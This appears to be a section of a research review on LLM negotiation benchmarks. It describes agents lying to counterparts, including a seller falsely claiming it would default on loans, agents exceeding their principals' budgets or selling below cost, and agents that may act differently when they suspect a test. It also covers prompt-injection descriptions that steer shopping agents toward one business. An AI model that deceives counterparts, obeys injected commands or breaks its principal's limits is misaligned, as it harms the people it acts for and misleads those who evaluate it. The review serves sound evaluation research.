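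*Would a counterpart notice?* The reputation judge rates integrity, reliability, fairness, collaboration and conduct from the transcript. GPT-5.2 had the best reputation despite one of the highest lie rates, while Grok 3 Mini had the lowest lie rate but the worst reputation. The judge doesn't see the private instructions, so it can't check most of what the agents say. Real customers are in much the same position, so their ratings may do little to expose dishonest agents.

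### Pretending to be desperate

In early 2024, Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 to beg and pretend to be desperate. Its payoffs rose by about 20% against an ordinary copy of GPT-4. In other games, they told it to be cunning and insult its opponent. When dividing $100, the cunning agent got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. Its average payoff was still only about $49, close to that of an ordinary agent, because more negotiations collapsed. Since the agent was told to be both cunning and insulting, the experiment can't show which behavior caused the collapses.

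*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, a later study, used six models from 2024 in a similar sale, with a seller's cost of 40 and a buyer's limit of 60. It gave both sides a range of personalities and counted any price above 50 as a win for the seller.

| Personality | Average price when selling | Sellers' win rate | Average price when buying | Buyers' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 33% | 51.0 | 48% |
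| Desperate | 47.5 | 44% | 46.7 | 61% |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 64% | 47.0 | 62% |
| Competitive | 56.0 | 65% | 46.4 | 63% |

Desperation helped buyers. It also raised sellers' win rate but not their average price, so the win rate alone would have been misleading. Competitive agents did about as well as cunning ones in both roles, which suggests that firm bargaining can earn as much as trickery.

Agents that pretend to be desperate often make false statements as well as applying pressure. In one negotiation, a seller with a cost of 40 called 50 its lowest possible price and said it could not go lower without defaulting on its loans. In its private reasoning, the buyer took the seller's emotional state as a sign that this was true, and it accepted.

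These models are now old. The TERMS-Bench results suggest that a counterpart's warmth or pressure can still sway models from 2026, but that evidence is less direct. Repeating the begging experiment with current models would be cheap. The new experiment should include a version in which the seller really does have an urgent deadline, because an agent that ignores every plea could miss useful information about what the other side will accept.

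### Misleading descriptions in a marketplace

Most of the deception described so far happens during a conversation. Bansal and colleagues tested a form that starts earlier, in the descriptions that customers' agents read when they search Magentic Marketplace. One business used one of six kinds of description:

- an honest description, as a control
- false awards and certificates
- invented reviews and claims of popularity
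- alarming claims about competitors
- text posing as an instruction to choose that business
- a stronger version of this, posing as an emergency warning about the competitors

The last two are prompt injections, in which someone hides a command in material that an agent is supposed to treat as information. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments the business received.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all five manipulations almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini when choosing restaurants. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable and often sent all their payments to the manipulative business after prompt injections. False awards and popularity claims also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

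Qwen3-14B made few payments to any business, including manipulative ones. An agent that often fails to complete purchases can look hard to manipulate, so researchers should also report how often it buys from an honest business. They should compare each manipulation with the control too, since the business might have made some of its sales without manipulation.

A low score for a manipulation shows only that one text failed. A dishonest business could try hundreds of versions and keep the one that attracted the most agents. A stronger test would use current models, give the attacker a fixed number of attempts to improve its text, and then try the best version on agents the attacker had not practised against.

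### A saboteur and a harmful clause

In a negotiation among several parties, a dishonest agent may want no deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues added saboteurs to LLM-Deliberation, their six-party negotiation over a building project, along with greedy players, who put their own score first. The saboteur's instructions allow any tactic, including deception, and suggest isolating one other party by promoting contracts that this party will oppose. A contract needs the support of at least five parties, so the saboteur can block it if one other party also votes against it.

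Greedy players and saboteurs need different measures. A greedy player succeeds by getting more from a contract that still passes, so the measure is how the gains are divided. The deal rate is the measure for a saboteur, who succeeds when the talks fail. A fair comparison for either uses the same game with an ordinary player in that seat.

The designers told the saboteur to cause harm, just as Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 to beg. Such experiments can show how well a model deceives and how well others resist, but not how often it would deceive without being told to. PieArena is more informative on that question because it looks for lies that arise in ordinary negotiations.

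AgenticPay includes a small test of a different trick. Liu and colleagues wrote a buyer that offers the full asking price but adds an extreme condition in ordinary prose, such as a right to a refund for 100 years or a rent frozen for life. The scoring program reads only the structured contract, so it would have ignored the condition and given an excellent score to a seller that accepted it.

Both seller models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, consistently refused the clauses. That is encouraging, but the test covered only two models and one scripted buyer, and the clauses were obviously unreasonable. A seller might still accept a refund period of 180 days where 30 is normal. Researchers could make the clauses gradually less extreme to find the point at which sellers start accepting them. They should also include harmless clauses, because a seller that rejects every addition would pass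 the test but lose good customers.

### When agents break their own principal's limits

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from PieArena's, measured how often agents broke financial limits in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Nine models traded phones, cars, homes and other real products, each buying from and selling to every other model. Buyers had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no deal could respect both sides' limits, so the agents should have walked away.

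| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller accepted less than its cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

o3 negotiated best overall, but it broke its instructions by exceeding its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o mini.

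The overall rates understate the danger for people with little money. No buyer exceeded its budget when it had the retail price or more to spend, so all the violations occurred at the three lower budgets. If the rates cover all negotiations equally, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in about 20% of negotiations at those budgets. Its rate of selling below cost also reached almost 18.5% when buyers had the lowest budget.

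Small differences between models are less certain. GPT-4o extracted the prices and decided whether the buyer had accepted, so a misread message could create a false violation. When violation rates are below 1%, a few such errors could change the models' ranking.

Agents also accepted bad deals without breaking a limit. Buyers with large budgets sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend, even though their instructions were not to reveal this unless necessary. Larger budgets generally led to smaller discounts, and the average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the budget settings with the highest and lowest discounts. An agent that can see a whole bank balance may therefore bargain less hard than one with a tight limit. Some weaker buyers instead kept asking for a lower price until they ran out of rounds, even after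 the seller had given a firm minimum.

Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models usually respect a simple price limit, as nearly all of them did on TERMS-Bench. In PieArena, nine of 13 models respected their outside option in at least 99.7% of cases. But PieArena's designers had already screened out models that failed basic checks of this kind, so its results are probably better than models in general would achieve.

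Limits are harder to respect when the agent has to add up several terms. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 always respected its outside option when negotiating only a price, but did so 96.8% of the time when negotiating several terms. When it also had the planning software, the rate fell to 89.6%. An agent that miscalculates what a deal is worth can break its principal's limit without any sign that it meant to.

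Judging by AgenticPay's published averages, the problem can be much larger. InternVL3-38B ran out of time in only 8.2% of tasks, and its agreed contracts reached 57% of the maximum joint surplus on average. Its average over all tasks was 29% when Liu and colleagues counted failed and invalid deals as zero, which implies valid deals in about half of the tasks (0.29 / 0.57). Roughly 40% of tasks therefore probably ended in a contract that left one side worse off than no deal. A program could prevent most of these mistakes by calculating each contract's value for the agent's own side and blocking any that falls below zero.

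### What if the agent suspects a test?

An agent may behave differently if it thinks nobody real is on the other side. As with collusion, this could make its conduct look either better or worse in a test than it would be in a real market.

Several of these benchmarks give agents reason to suspect a test. The study of personalities used an invented currency called ZUP, and PieArena used cases like those common in business courses. A buyer that pays full price and asks for a century of refunds is also unusual enough to look like a test. An agent that refuses such a clause could be showing sound judgement about contracts, could have recognized the test, or both.

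A test that finds no lies can be much weaker evidence of honesty if the agent suspected it was being tested. Suppose an agent tells no lies in 100 independent negotiations. If it would behave the same way in real use, the 95% upper limit on the share of negotiations in which it lies is about 3%. But if it suspected a test in 90 of them and would have been honest in those anyway, only the other 10 show how it ordinarily behaves, and the upper limit rises to about 26%.

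Researchers can check an agent's written reasoning for suspicion that it is being tested and report those negotiations separately. This won't catch an agent that suspects a test without writing it down, and it could mislead if strange scenarios cause both suspicion and bad behaviour. A better experiment would randomly assign clues that the negotiation is a test. For example, half of the agents could trade in an invented currency and half in dollars, with the same values and counterparts. If lying or overspending differed between the groups, the apparent realism of the test would be affecting the result.

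Records from real use would provide another check, at least for conduct that a program can verify. A company can compare every payment its agent makes with the customer's budget, whatever the agent infers about its situation. Lies are harder to detect this way because nobody has a complete list of the facts outside a test.
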